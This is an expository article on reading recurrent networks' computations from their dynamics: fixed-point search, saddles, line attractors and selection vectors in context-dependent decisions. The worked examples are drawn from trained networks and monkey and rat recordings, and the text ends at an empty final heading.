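# Reading an Agent's Decision Process from the Geometry of Its Recurrent Dynamics

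## Recurrent networks as dynamical systems

A recurrent neural network (RNN) computes its next internal state from its current state and current input, so an input from long ago can still affect what it does now. A feedforward network keeps no state between inputs. Engineers train recurrent networks to classify sentences, steer simulated animals and play games. Neuroscientists use them to model brain circuits, whose neurons also send signals back to one another.

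A training algorithm adjusts a network's connection strengths until its outputs are correct on the designer's examples, but nobody specifies the method the trained network uses. In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak proposed looking for that method by treating the network as a dynamical system, meaning a set of variables and a rule for how they change, and studying its behavior over time.

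An agent is anything that receives observations and acts on them. If a researcher can record an agent's internal state from moment to moment, can they tell from how that state moves what the agent is holding in memory, what makes it switch from one activity to another, and how it arrives at a choice? *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2026) contrasts analyzing this movement with attribution methods, which score how strongly each input word affected an output but largely treat the recurrent core as a black box. An attribution score might identify the important word in a sentence, but it would not show how the network kept that word in memory while processing the next ten.

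### States, trajectories and flow fields

The state of a system is the set of variables that, together with the present input, determines what happens next without any need for the past history. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) uses this definition for both brains and artificial networks. A pendulum's state is its position and velocity together. Position alone is not enough, because a pendulum at the bottom of its arc may be moving left or right. In a recurrent network, the state is the activity of all the units at one moment. The state space has one axis per unit, so each state is a single point in it.

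The update rule determines how the point representing the network's state moves. In a network that runs in discrete steps, the rule gives the next state, x(t+1) = F(x(t), u(t)), where x is the state and u is the input. In continuous time, it gives a velocity, dx/dt = F(x, u). The path that the point follows on one run is a trajectory. If the input stays constant, the rule assigns a direction and a speed to every state, including states that the run never visited, and together these make up the flow field.

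Brains fit this scheme less neatly than artificial networks do. A complete state would include ion channels and chemical signals as well as the spikes of every neuron, and every circuit in a brain receives outside input. Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, accept firing rates as the state if they are enough to predict how the circuit evolves over the relevant timescale. This condition has to be checked against data, and a recording may not meet it.

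### A choice in two variables

A fixed point is a state where the arrows of the flow field vanish, so the system stays there as long as the input is constant. The Jacobian at that point, the matrix of partial derivatives of F, describes how a small displacement from it grows, shrinks or rotates. Eigenvectors are the directions along which the Jacobian only scales a displacement, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and describe rotation. In continuous time, a displacement along an eigenvector changes as e^(λt), so it decays if the eigenvalue λ is negative and grows if λ is positive.

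Sussillo and Barak illustrate their method on a system small enough to solve by hand:

x₁′ = (1 − x₁²)x₂

x₂′ = x₁/2 − x₂

The primes stand for rates of change. At a fixed point both rates are zero. The second equation then requires x₂ = x₁/2, and putting this into the first gives (1 − x₁²)x₁/2 = 0, so x₁ is 0, 1 or −1. The fixed points are (0, 0), (1, 1/2) and (−1, −1/2).

The Jacobian has the rows (−2x₁x₂, 1 − x₁²) and (1/2, −1). At the origin these become (0, 1) and (1/2, −1), and the eigenvalues, which solve λ² + λ − 1/2 = 0, are about 0.37 and −1.37. The origin is therefore a saddle, a fixed point that attracts the state along some directions and repels it along others. In a large network, the interesting saddles usually attract along most directions and repel along very few. At (1, 1/2) the rows are (−1, 0) and (1/2, −1), and both eigenvalues are −1. The same holds at (−1, −1/2). Small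 displacements from either point die away, so both are attractors.

The dynamics can be interpreted as a choice between two outcomes, one for each attractor. An attractor's basin is the set of states that end up at it. The border between the two basins runs through the saddle, along the direction in which the saddle attracts, and near the origin it is close to the line x₂ = −1.37x₁. If the system starts at (0.1, −0.1), just above the line, it settles at (1, 1/2). If it starts at (0.1, −0.2), just below, it settles at (−1, −1/2). Both starting states have the same x₁, so someone who recorded only that variable could not tell them apart or predict which outcome would follow. Even in this small example, the outcome depends on a combination of variables, which the saddle's eigenvectors give.

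The linear calculation holds only near the fixed point. Farther out, the border bends and the squared term in the first equation dominates. *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics* (Vyas, Golub and colleagues, 2020) shows the same limit with the Duffing oscillator, a standard nonlinear system with three fixed points. Linear approximations do well near each fixed point but badly on the wide loops around all three. A network with a thousand units can't be solved by hand, so Sussillo and Barak search for its fixed points numerically.

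An attractor, in Khona and Fiete's definition, is a minimal set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. The set can be a single point, but it can also be a loop or a line. A limit cycle is a closed loop of states around which the system keeps circulating, which suits rhythmic output. A line attractor is a continuous row of fixed points. The state can rest anywhere along the row, so the state's position can represent a graded quantity, such as how much evidence has come in so far. Real systems rarely have a perfect row, and researchers also apply the term to rows of slow points, where the motion is negligible over the length of the task. Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Data-driven reduced modeling of neural dynamics*, object that the threshold for "slow" is subjective and that a row of slow points is not strictly an attractor.

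### How long a displacement lasts

In a discrete-time network, an eigenvalue is a multiplier per step, so the border between decay and growth is at an absolute value of 1 instead of at 0. After n steps, a displacement is λⁿ times its original size. It halves in under 7 steps when λ = 0.9, about 69 steps when λ = 0.99, and about 693 when λ = 0.999. Some researchers prefer the time constant |1/ln|λ||, which is the number of steps until about 37 percent of the displacement remains. It is roughly 100 for 0.99 and 1,000 for 0.999. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) points out that a step is a token in a network that reads text, so the time constant gives the memory span roughly in words.

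A graded memory is also delicate. Moving the eigenvalue from 0.999 to 0.99, a change of less than one percent, makes the memory last only a tenth as long. A line attractor needs an eigenvalue of exactly 1 along the line and smaller ones in all other directions. Khona and Fiete explain that in a network of roughly linear neurons, this happens only if the feedback precisely cancels the natural decay of activity. The network corrects noise that pushes activity off the line but not along it, so errors along the line accumulate with a variance proportional to the elapsed time. The variance is also inversely proportional to the number of neurons, so larger networks remember more accurately. As with noise, only part of an input's push survives as movement along the line, and a direction called the selection vector determines how much.

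A system can hold a memory without eigenvalues near 1, though. In the two-variable system, both attractors have eigenvalues of −1, so a small displacement of x₁ shrinks to 37 percent within one unit of time, and the system quickly loses the details of how it arrived. Yet it stays at the attractor it reached as long as nothing disturbs it, so it stores one bit, left or right, indefinitely. Fast decay protects that bit because noise dies away before it can carry the state across the border between basins. The stability of a discrete memory depends on how hard it is to leave the basin, whereas an eigenvalue measures how long a small difference within the basin survives.

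### A fixed point belongs to an input

So far the input has stayed constant. Changing it changes the arrows that F(x, u) gives, and with them the fixed points. Adding a constant input u to the second equation of the example gives x₂′ = x₁/2 − x₂ + u. With u = 0.1, the attractors move slightly, to (1, 0.6) and (−1, −0.4), and the saddle moves to (−0.2, 0). A state at the origin, previously at rest, now lies to the right of the border. The input has tipped the choice, and the flow carries the state to the right-hand attractor.

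As the input u grows, the saddle moves left until, at u = 1/2, it collides with the left-hand attractor, which then stops attracting. Above that value, the input no longer just biases the choice but determines it, because every state with x₁ between −1 and 1 ends up on the right. A qualitative change like this in the flow field, at a particular value of an input or parameter, is called a bifurcation.

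Even very weak input can eliminate a stable state. Ceni, Ashwin and colleagues (2020), in *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks*, analysed a network with a single unit, whose next state is tanh(1.01x + wu), with inputs u between −1 and 1 and an adjustable gain w. Without input it has two stable states, near 0.17 and −0.17, so it can hold one bit. A constant value of wu of about 0.0007 is enough to make one of them merge with the unstable point between them and vanish. Ceni and colleagues fed the unit random inputs at three gains, keeping its recurrent weight at 1.01. At a gain of 0.0006 the unit retained the bit, with some starting states staying on one side and some on the other. At 0.01 all starting states converged on one trajectory, which hopped back and forth between the places where the stable states had been. At 0.05 the hopping stopped and the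 state wandered around zero.

When inputs vary at every step, the state may never reach a fixed point. In another of their examples, the input to a two-unit network switches at random between two values, each with its own pair of attractors, and the state keeps moving toward the current pair. Almost every starting state still joins one of two moving trajectories, so the state continues to reflect which side it began on. The memory is in these trajectories, though a list of fixed points helps to explain the behaviour.

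Researchers handle inputs in several ways. The simplest is to set the input to zero or a typical value and study the resulting flow field. This works well when inputs are brief pulses and the network runs without them most of the time. For an input that stays on, such as a cue indicating which task the agent should perform, Vyas and colleagues recommend treating it as a context and computing a separate set of fixed points for each value. Marraffa and colleagues followed the fixed points of a 100-unit decision network while varying its sensory input continuously, and found four bifurcations within a narrow range around zero. *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions* (Luo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) instead splits the motion into F(x, 0), which is what the system would do by itself, and F(x, u) − F(x, 0), which is what the input adds.

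### Description, mechanism, intervention

Claims about how a recurrent network's state moves vary in strength. The weakest only describe the recorded trajectories, for example as lying near a curve or ending in two clusters. Stronger claims propose a mechanism, which explains the trajectories by a flow field. For example, the two clusters might be attributed to two attractors with a saddle between them. The strongest claims are that an intervention has confirmed the mechanism, meaning that researchers displaced the state or altered the system and the result matched what the flow field predicted.

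A model can reproduce recordings without capturing the mechanism that produced them. If we had only recordings of the two-variable system that end near (1, 1/2) or (−1, −1/2), a saddle would explain them, but so would an upstream system that had already made the choice and was pushing the state toward one of those points. The same problem arises with brain data. *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* reports that models in which context changes the inputs and models in which it changes the internal dynamics both explain the same recordings, and that perturbing the activity or the inputs could distinguish them. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) notes that a whole-brain model's agreement with data establishes that a mechanism is compatible with the observations, not that it is the actual cause.

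An intervention distinguishes the candidate explanations because they make different predictions about states the system does not visit on its own. If a saddle determines the choice in the example, shifting the state from (0.1, −0.1) by 0.05 to the left should reverse the outcome, while a shift of the same length parallel to the border should not change it. If an upstream system determines the choice, neither shift should affect the outcome. Vyas and colleagues describe such an experiment by Inagaki and colleagues (2019) on mice that had to wait before responding. During the wait, activity in a premotor area moved toward one of two stable states. When the experimenters disturbed this activity with light, it usually recovered. Occasionally it switched to the other state, and the mouse made the wrong movement. These errors are the most persuasive evidence because they link the attractor to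 the animal's behavior.

Khona and Fiete regard low-dimensional activity and a quick return after a disturbance as necessary but not sufficient signs of an attractor, because a region that merely receives low-dimensional input from elsewhere would show both. They give more weight to whether the same set of states persists when conditions change, including when the relevant input is absent. The neurons that track a rodent's head direction pass this test. Their joint activity forms a ring while the animal is awake and the same ring in REM sleep, when there is no real heading to impose it.

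Trained networks are far easier to work with in this respect because a researcher can read every weight, set the state to whatever a hypothesis requires, and rerun the network from there as often as necessary. With animals, the flow field usually comes from a latent dynamical model, a model with few variables that researchers fit to the recorded activity. Displacing the state of the fitted model tests only the model, so researchers still have to disturb the brain to find out whether it responds in the same way.

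## Finding the fixed points of a network that stores three bits

A simulation that runs for long enough usually settles at an attractor. Running it backward in time finds repellers, which push the state away in every direction. Neither approach finds saddles, because a state that comes close to one almost always leaves again. But the border between two basins runs through a saddle, so we need to find saddles to explain how a network switches between attractors. In 2013, Sussillo and Barak published a method that finds all three kinds of fixed point, and tried it on a network of 1,000 units that stores three bits.

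### Minimizing the speed

For a network that follows dx/dt = F(x), the method uses the quantity

q(x) = ½|F(x)|²

This is half the squared speed, the same expression as the kinetic energy of an object with unit mass. It is zero at every fixed point, stable or not, and positive everywhere else. An optimizer that minimizes q can end at a saddle as easily as at an attractor, because it does not follow the network's own motion. In the earlier two-variable example, the system moves from (0.2, 0.1) to the attractor at (1, 1/2), but minimizing q from the same state leads to the saddle at the origin.

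The full procedure has six steps:

1. Run the trained network on its task and record the states it passes through.
2. Draw a random sample of these states as starting points.
3. Minimize q from each starting point with a standard optimizer.
4. Sort the end points by their final q. A value near the optimizer's tolerance indicates a fixed point, and a larger value below some chosen cutoff indicates a slow point.
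5. Compute the Jacobian at each point, with its eigenvalues and eigenvectors.
6. Classify the points by how many unstable directions they have. An attractor has none, and a typical saddle in a trained network has one or two.

Slow points are worth keeping because a linear approximation can work near them too. The linear term has to be large compared with the velocity at the slow point, and larger than the terms due to the flow field's curvature.

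### Eight memories and sixteen saddles

The three-bit network has three inputs and three outputs. Each input is zero except for occasional brief pulses of +1 or −1. Each output has to hold the sign of the last pulse on its own input and ignore pulses on the other two. Engineers call a device that does this a flip-flop. Training changed only the weights from the network to its outputs, but this reshaped the flow field because the outputs feed back into the network.

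Sussillo and Barak ran the network through every transition between memories and sampled 600 states from the trajectories. Minimizations started from these states, with the inputs set to zero, ended at 26 distinct fixed points. Eight are attractors, one for each combination of three bits. Sixteen are saddles with one unstable direction and 999 stable ones. The last two have four unstable directions each and no obvious use, and the trajectories leaving them lead to three different memories.

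If a simulation starts slightly to one side of a saddle with one unstable direction, it runs to a memory on that side. Sussillo and Barak tested whether the network passes these saddles when it switches memories. They picked one transition, from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1), and raised the amplitude of the input pulse in small steps from 0 to 1. Larger pulses brought the trajectories closer to the saddle, until the state switched to the new memory.

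This is the result we would expect if there were a saddle on the border. A pulse of exactly the critical size would leave the state on the border, where the flow leads into the saddle. A slightly weaker or stronger pulse leaves the state just off the border, so it first approaches the saddle and then turns off to one side. Because the experiment is an intervention that tests a graded prediction, it is much better evidence than a plot of trajectories, but it covers only one of the 24 possible one-bit switches.

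Eight memories at the corners of a cube have 12 pairs of neighbors, so 12 saddles would be enough to separate them. The network has 16, with more than one between some pairs. Sussillo and Barak point out that networks designed to store eight patterns have no such extra saddles, but a network can be designed to include them. *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors* (2018) describes a hand-built two-bit network with four attractors and eight one-direction saddles, as many as there are one-bit switches if each direction counts separately. The same pattern for three bits would give 24. The trained network's total, which nobody specified, falls between 12 and 24.

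The layout of the memories seems to depend little on the type of network. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) repeated the task with several architectures, and in all of them the trajectories roughly traced the corners of a cube.

### A sine-wave generator and a moving average

A memory network spends most of its time near its attractors, whereas a network that produces a rhythm may never come near a fixed point. Sussillo and Barak trained 200 units to output a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies, which a constant input selects. They searched the flow field of each input value separately, with the input left on. Every search found a fixed point in the middle of the loop that the state travels around. (The four slowest oscillations had another one outside the loop.)

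Each central point has two unstable directions, which belong to a complex pair of eigenvalues, so a state near it spirals outward. The imaginary part of these eigenvalues gives the speed of rotation, which closely matched the target frequency for all 51 inputs. The loops lie far from their centers, where a linear approximation could easily have failed, but along every loop the linear term was at least twice the size of the quadratic one. The eigenvalues don't explain the size of the loop, because a purely linear outward spiral would grow forever. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* also reports a single fixed point in the middle of each oscillation in the other architectures it compares.

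Sussillo and Barak's last network, with 100 units, outputs the average of the last two pulses it received. The pulses last one second, take any value between −1 and 1, and arrive 5 to 30 seconds apart, so the network has to store two continuous values. A designer might give it a plane of attracting fixed points, with one dimension for each value. Training instead produced an approximate version, a two-dimensional surface of slow points, each with two eigenvalues near zero and 98 that correspond to fast decay. Only two points on the surface were slow enough to count as fixed points. When Sussillo and Barak ran the network for 1,000 seconds from states on the surface, it drifted along paths organized by these two points. The drift hardly matters over a trial of about 30 seconds, so a surface of slow points can serve in place of a true plane attractor.

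To check how much of the computation the linear approximations capture, they replaced the network with 2,000 linear systems, one per slow point, and at each moment used the system whose slow point was closest to the current state. After each pulse, the network has to store the new value and move the previous value into the place of the older one. The linear systems had a mean squared error of 0.0067 for storing the new value and 0.074 for moving the previous one. These are typical errors of about 0.08 and 0.27 on pulses that range from −1 to 1, so the linear systems store values well but shift them only roughly. The task was also made easier by running the full network during each pulse and switching to the linear systems afterward.

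The surface does not depend on finely tuned weights. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.006 to the recurrent weights sped up the slow points and made the output drift, but the surface stayed in roughly the same place and the mean squared error remained below 0.01.

### What the search can miss or invent

The procedure finds fixed points near the states it starts from, but it does not indicate when the list is complete. The list of 26 for the three-bit network is incomplete, because the network must have an odd number of fixed points when it receives no input. Its equations then contain only the decay term −x and weighted sums of tanh(x), both of which change sign when x does. The state with every unit at zero is therefore a fixed point, and every other fixed point x has a mirror image at −x.

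The search missed more than one fixed point. Activity in this network cannot grow without limit, so the Poincaré–Hopf theorem requires the fixed points with an even number of unstable directions to outnumber those with an odd number by exactly one, barring degenerate cases. The search found 10 with an even number and 16 with an odd number, so at least seven more with an even number must exist. Three perfectly independent bits, each with two attractors and a saddle between them, would satisfy the rule with 27 points: 8 attractors, 12 saddles with one unstable direction, 6 with two, and 1 with three. The missing points probably lie away from the paths the network takes when it switches one bit. If so, the account of switching still holds.

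Katz and Reggia (2016), in *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers*, knew of no efficient method for locating all fixed points of an arbitrary network. Their method picks a direction and follows the curve of states where the velocity is parallel to that direction. Every fixed point lies on this curve, but the curve may be in separate pieces, so following one piece can miss fixed points on the others. On one 64-unit network, their method found 694 fixed points that a conventional local search missed, but missed 476 that the local search found.

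Tolerances also differ between papers. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) starts from only six states per rhythm, the average activity and five small perturbations of it, and accepts a fixed point if q is below 10⁻¹⁰. *JEDI* (2026) uses 10⁻¹⁵ for a memory task and 10⁻⁹ for recordings from motor cortex. Sussillo and Barak set their optimizer's tolerance to 10⁻³⁰ for the three-bit network. These numbers are not strictly comparable because definitions of q differ by a factor of two and in their unit of time. If q is the squared distance moved in one step, 10⁻¹⁰ allows movement of 0.00001 per step, which adds up to 0.01 over 1,000 steps. Whether that is negligible depends on the length of the task and the distance between the states the network must keep apart.

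The optimizer can also stop where no fixed point exists. The slope of q is the transposed Jacobian multiplied by the velocity, and this product can be zero even though the velocity is not. Sussillo and Barak give a small example:

x₁′ = x₂ − (x₁² + 1/4 + a)

x₂′ = x₁ − x₂

For negative a, the system has an attractor and a saddle. They merge at a = 0 and vanish when a is positive, but q keeps a local minimum at (1/2, 1/2 + a/2), where its value is a²/4. Sussillo and Barak call this a ghost. With a = 0.00001, the minimum has q = 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ and would pass a cutoff of 10⁻¹⁰. A state near the ghost would still move past it after roughly 2,000 units of time, so mistaking the ghost for a memory matters only if the task is long. Ghosts can also affect the computation by slowing trajectories and funneling them into a common path.

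### Automating the search

Golub and Sussillo (2018), in *FixedPointFinder*, turned the procedure into a software toolbox. It now works with any differentiable update rule in PyTorch or TensorFlow, the standard libraries for building neural networks. The user supplies the starting states and a constant input for each, and the toolbox returns the fixed points with their Jacobians. In the worked example, it finds eight attractors with saddles between them in a 16-unit network trained on the three-bit task. The toolbox saves users from programming the search themselves, but it doesn't guarantee finding every fixed point. Users still have to judge how many starting states are enough, and the amount of computation grows with that number.

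A list of fixed points also doesn't specify which one to use for a state that lies between several of them. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo, in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021), train a second network alongside the main one to take the current state and output a nearby fixed or slow point. A linear system built from the main network's Jacobian at that point then predicts the next state. The main network and the linear system are both trained to solve the task, with penalties for any disagreement between them and for any movement of the main network's state at the chosen points.

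On the three-bit task, with 100 units, the linear system's average relative error was 0.036, compared with 0.290 for an ordinarily trained network linearized around its nearest fixed points. The test was easier for the ordinary method because it received the true state before every step, while the linear system ran through whole trials on its own.

Along with the improvement, joint training changed the network's fixed points. It produced eight marginally stable fixed points instead of the structure that ordinary training produces, even when Smith and colleagues started from the weights of an ordinary network. The resulting network is easier to explain, which helps someone building a new model but not someone who wants to understand an existing one. On two other problems, the fixed points changed little. The method is not guaranteed to find every fixed point, though one can tell from its prediction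 error when switching between linear systems describes a network badly.

### Exact solutions for rectified units

For some networks, we can calculate fixed points exactly, without a tolerance. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The update rule is therefore linear for any given pattern of positive and negative units, and each pattern defines a region of state space with its own linear system. Solving that system gives a candidate, which is a fixed point of the network if it lies in the same region.

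A single unit with the update z → 0.5z − max(z, 0) + 1 has two regions, negative z and positive z, each with its own linear rule. For negative z the rule is 0.5z + 1, whose fixed point is 2. Since 2 is positive, it is not a fixed point of the unit. For positive z the rule is −0.5z + 1, whose fixed point is 2/3. This is positive, so it is a fixed point of the unit. With M units there can be 2^M regions, or about 10³⁰ for 100 units, which is far too many to check one by one.

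*Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues, 2023) presents a shortcut called SCYFI. When a candidate lies in a different region, the algorithm moves to that region and solves again, as the single-unit example moved from negative to positive z. When it gets stuck, it restarts from a random region. It also finds cycles, in which the state returns after k steps, whereas minimizing q finds only fixed points.

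Every point that SCYFI returns is exact, up to rounding. With enough random restarts, the search almost surely finds every fixed point, but it gives no sign when it has found them all. Eisenmann and colleagues prove that it finishes in linear time if the weights meet a condition that makes every update bring any two states closer together. Such a network has a single fixed point and cannot store even one bit, so the proof does not cover memory networks. But in measurements on larger networks built around one known fixed point, with realistic sets of eigenvalues, the number of regions searched grew no faster than polynomially with the number of units.

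Tamura and Tanaka (2026), in *From Redundancy to Minimality*, returned to the three-bit task with networks in which only a few units are rectified. Each combination of active and inactive rectified units defines a region with at most one isolated fixed point, so eight memories need at least three rectified units and the ideal set of 27 points needs at least five. They compared their trained networks' fixed points with that ideal set. All the networks that reached a minimal solution with six rectified units had the eight memories in the right places, but those trained directly had only about 24 percent of the expected saddles. Training a larger network first and then simplifying it raised this to 41 percent. The fixed points come from linear equations, so a loose numerical tolerance can't explain the shortfall. Networks that store the same three bits can evidently differ a good deal in the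 saddles between their memories.

### Tracing the border between basins

Even a complete list of fixed points describes the border between two basins only near the saddles. To predict whether a given push will change the stored bit, a researcher needs the rest of it. Dabholkar and Barak (2025), in *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions*, train a neural network to compute a function ψ that is zero exactly on the border. It has to satisfy

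∇ψ(x)·F(x) = λψ(x), with λ > 0

which means that ψ grows exponentially along every trajectory on which it isn't zero. For the one-variable system x′ = x − x³, with attractors at 1 and −1, a solution for λ = 1 is x/√|1 − x²|. It is zero at the border, x = 0, and grows without limit toward either attractor.

On a 64-unit network that stores one bit, the learned border closely matched the crossings that simulations found along curved paths between the attractors. Dabholkar and Barak then used ψ to find a small displacement that would flip the bit. It was shorter than the displacement needed when pushing straight toward the other attractor, so the obvious direction is not necessarily the most effective.

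The equation also has unwanted solutions, such as functions that are zero throughout a basin. Extra terms in the training discourage these solutions but don't rule them out. When there are several borders, one function may capture only some of the borders. The method is not guaranteed to be accurate, and the largest case tested had 64 units.

*Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues, 2026) constructs the border piece by piece for ReLU networks. The algorithm starts at a saddle found with SCYFI. Within the saddle's region, the states that flow into the saddle form a flat surface along its stable eigenvectors. The algorithm samples points on this surface, runs them backward in time into neighboring regions, fits a flat or curved piece there, and repeats. Running backward requires each state to have only one possible predecessor, so training includes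 a penalty that encourages this.

In a 15-dimensional network that chooses between two options, the algorithm found two attractors at nearly equal distances from the border, 0.34 and 0.32. In a 25-dimensional model fitted to recordings from a cortical neuron, the resting state was 1.2 from the border and the spiking cycle was 2.3 away at its lowest point. So, at least in the model, a smaller disturbance can start the spiking than can stop it at that point.

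Earlier methods for tracing such surfaces worked in about five dimensions at most. In the worst case, the computation the new algorithm needs doubles with every added rectified unit, though trained networks tend to use far fewer regions than the maximum possible. The algorithm also fails where chaos folds the surface into a fractal, and it can trace only the borders that belong to saddles already found.

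## Choosing which evidence counts: monkeys, rats and trained networks

The three-bit network never has to ignore an input altogether, because every pulse sets or confirms some bit. Most agents do have to, because the same sight or sound can be crucial for one task and a distraction in another. An agent could block irrelevant signals before they reach the circuit that decides. Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) proposed in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* that the irrelevant signal instead reaches this circuit in full, and the recurrent dynamics then undo its effect. They based this on recordings from two monkeys and the fixed points of a trained network. Their account of the network has held up well, but the recordings turned out to fit other mechanisms too.

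### The same dots, two questions

The monkeys, A and F, watched a patch of moving red and green dots for 750 milliseconds. A cue indicated whether they should judge the main direction of motion or the more common color, and after a delay they answered by looking at one of two targets. The motion and color evidence varied independently in direction and strength from trial to trial, so the two features often favored different targets. Both monkeys' choices depended mostly on the relevant feature and only weakly on the irrelevant one.

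Mante and colleagues recorded activity in and around the frontal eye field, a part of prefrontal cortex involved in choosing eye movements. They collected 388 single-unit responses, each from one neuron, and 1,014 multi-unit responses, which pool the spikes of several neurons near an electrode. They recorded most of the units in separate sessions, so they averaged each unit's activity over trials of the same type and combined the averages into a single population state. They kept the 12 directions in which this state varied most. Within these, they used regression to find four axes that tracked the monkey's choice, the motion evidence, the color evidence and the context.

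While the dots were on, the state moved gradually along the choice axis toward one end or the other, as it should if its position represents accumulated evidence. It also swung out along the motion and color axes, farther when the evidence was stronger, and returned by the time the dots disappeared. These swings were only slightly smaller when the feature was irrelevant. In monkey A, strong motion during the color task pushed the state farther along the motion axis than medium-strength motion did during the motion task. Yet the monkey's choices depended heavily on the weaker, relevant motion and hardly at all on the strong, irrelevant motion.

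A filter that stops irrelevant evidence before it reaches prefrontal cortex does not easily explain this. Mante and colleagues also rejected two other explanations, in which context turns the motion axis toward the choice axis or the choice axis toward the motion axis, because each axis pointed in nearly the same direction in both contexts. For color in monkey F, however, they could neither accept nor reject early filtering, because the color signal looked much like the activity for a choice.

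### A line attractor for each context

To look for a mechanism, Mante and colleagues trained a recurrent network on a version of the same task. It received noisy motion and color evidence and a context input that stayed constant through each trial. At the end of the trial, it had to output +1 or −1, depending on which choice the relevant evidence favored. The context input did not weaken the irrelevant evidence, so the network itself had to select the relevant evidence.

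Like the monkeys' trajectories, the network's averaged trajectories moved gradually along a choice axis and swung out along the motion and color axes in both contexts. The swings lasted as long as the evidence in the network but faded earlier in the monkeys.

The researchers then searched for fixed points with the sensory inputs off and the context input on. In each context they found a row of fixed points along the choice axis, with an attractor at each end, one for each choice. At every point in the row, one eigenvalue is close to zero and the rest are strongly negative, so the row approximates a line attractor (or, more strictly, a slow manifold). The two rows never exist together because each occurs at a different value of the context input.

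Next, they placed the network at one of these fixed points, gave it a one-millisecond pulse of motion or color evidence, and watched it relax. Immediately after a motion pulse, the state had moved along the line by a similar amount in both contexts. As the network relaxed back to the line, the state moved farther in the same direction in the motion context, but in the color context it moved back, cancelling its initial movement. Color pulses did the opposite. A linear approximation around each fixed point reproduced these paths closely. This intervention is strong evidence about how the network selects its input, but only indirect evidence about the monkeys.

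### Why a pulse moves the state by s·i

Near a fixed point on the line, a small displacement r follows dr/dt = Mr, where M is the Jacobian. A line attractor gives M one eigenvalue of zero, and this eigenvalue has two eigenvectors. The right eigenvector ρ satisfies Mρ = 0. A displacement along ρ stays where it is, so ρ points along the line. The left eigenvector s, written as a row, satisfies sM = 0. It follows that

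d(s·r)/dt = s·(Mr) = (sM)·r = 0

The product s·r stays constant while the state relaxes. A brief pulse i moves the state to r = i, where s·r equals s·i. Every other component of the displacement then decays, which leaves the state on the line at some point cρ, where s·r equals c(s·ρ). Since s·r has not changed, c(s·ρ) = s·i, and if we scale s so that s·ρ = 1, then c = s·i.

The vector s is the selection vector, and it need not point along the line itself. A system with two variables is enough to show this. In the color context, let

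x′ = y

y′ = −y

so that M has the rows (0, 1) and (0, −1). States with y = 0 do not move, so the x-axis is the line attractor. The condition sM = 0 requires the two components of s to be equal, which gives s = (1, 1). Suppose that a pulse of motion evidence displaces the state by (0.5, −0.5). Then s·i = 0, and the pulse should have no lasting effect. It does move x to 0.5 at first, but y is now negative and pulls x back while it decays. The solution is x = 0.5e^(−t), which goes to zero.

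In the motion context, let one connection change sign:

x′ = −y

y′ = −y

The rows of M are now (0, −1) and (0, −1). The x-axis is still the line attractor, but the selection vector is (1, −1), so s·i = 1 for the same pulse. Again x jumps to 0.5, but y now pushes it up by another 0.5, and it settles at 1. A pulse of color evidence that initially displaces the state by (0.5, 0.5) ends up moving it by 1 along the line in the color context and leaves no trace in the motion context. Both kinds of evidence arrive unchanged in both contexts and initially move the state the same distance along the line, but the system accumulates only the relevant kind.

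The trained network works in the same way. Mante and colleagues found that, all along each row of fixed points, the selection vector was aligned with the relevant input and at right angles to the irrelevant one.

M can change between contexts even though the network's weights stay the same, because it also depends on the units' gains. Each unit's output is a curved function of its total input, and its gain is the slope of that curve at its current level of activity. The context input shifts the fixed points to a different part of state space, where the units have different gains. A unit on a flat part of its curve passes on little of what it receives, so a change of context can strengthen some routes through the network and weaken others.

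### Three ways to give an input more weight

Turning the selection vector is one way to make s·i larger when an input is relevant. Changing i would also work. Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, separate the possibilities with an identity:

Δ(s·i) = s̄·Δi + Δs·ī

Here Δ means the value in the relevant context minus the value in the irrelevant one, and a bar means the average of the two. The term Δs·ī is selection vector modulation, the mechanism in the example above. The term s̄·Δi is input modulation, which is direct when the input changes parallel to the line attractor and indirect when it changes perpendicular to it. Pagan and colleagues plot any network that solves the task as a point in a triangle. The point's position shows how much each of the three mechanisms contributes, and each corner represents a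 network that uses only one.

All three can be built into the two-variable system. In the irrelevant context, the selection vector is (1, 1) and the pulse is (0.5, −0.5), so the final effect is zero. Each row of the table shows one way to raise the effect to 1 in the relevant context. The last column gives how far apart the two contexts' states are along the line at time t after the pulse.

| Mechanism | Selection vector when relevant | Pulse when relevant | Difference between contexts at time t |
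|---|---|---|---|
| Direct input modulation | (1, 1) | (1.5, −0.5) | 1 |
| Indirect input modulation | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 − e^(−t) |
| Selection vector modulation | (1, −1) | (0.5, −0.5) | 1 − e^(−t) |

Context has its full effect at once with direct input modulation, but with the other two mechanisms its effect starts at zero and grows as the state relaxes. Measuring how the state moves along the line after a pulse can therefore reveal direct input modulation, but it can't distinguish indirect input modulation from selection vector modulation, because their curves are identical here.

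The division into three components assumes that the line attractor points in the same direction in both contexts. Pagan and colleagues found that this was close to true in their rats, whose choice axes in the two contexts differed by an average of 1.6 degrees. They cite another group's recordings from monkey parietal cortex in which the choice axis turned between contexts, a case that requires a fourth component.

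### What the linearization hid

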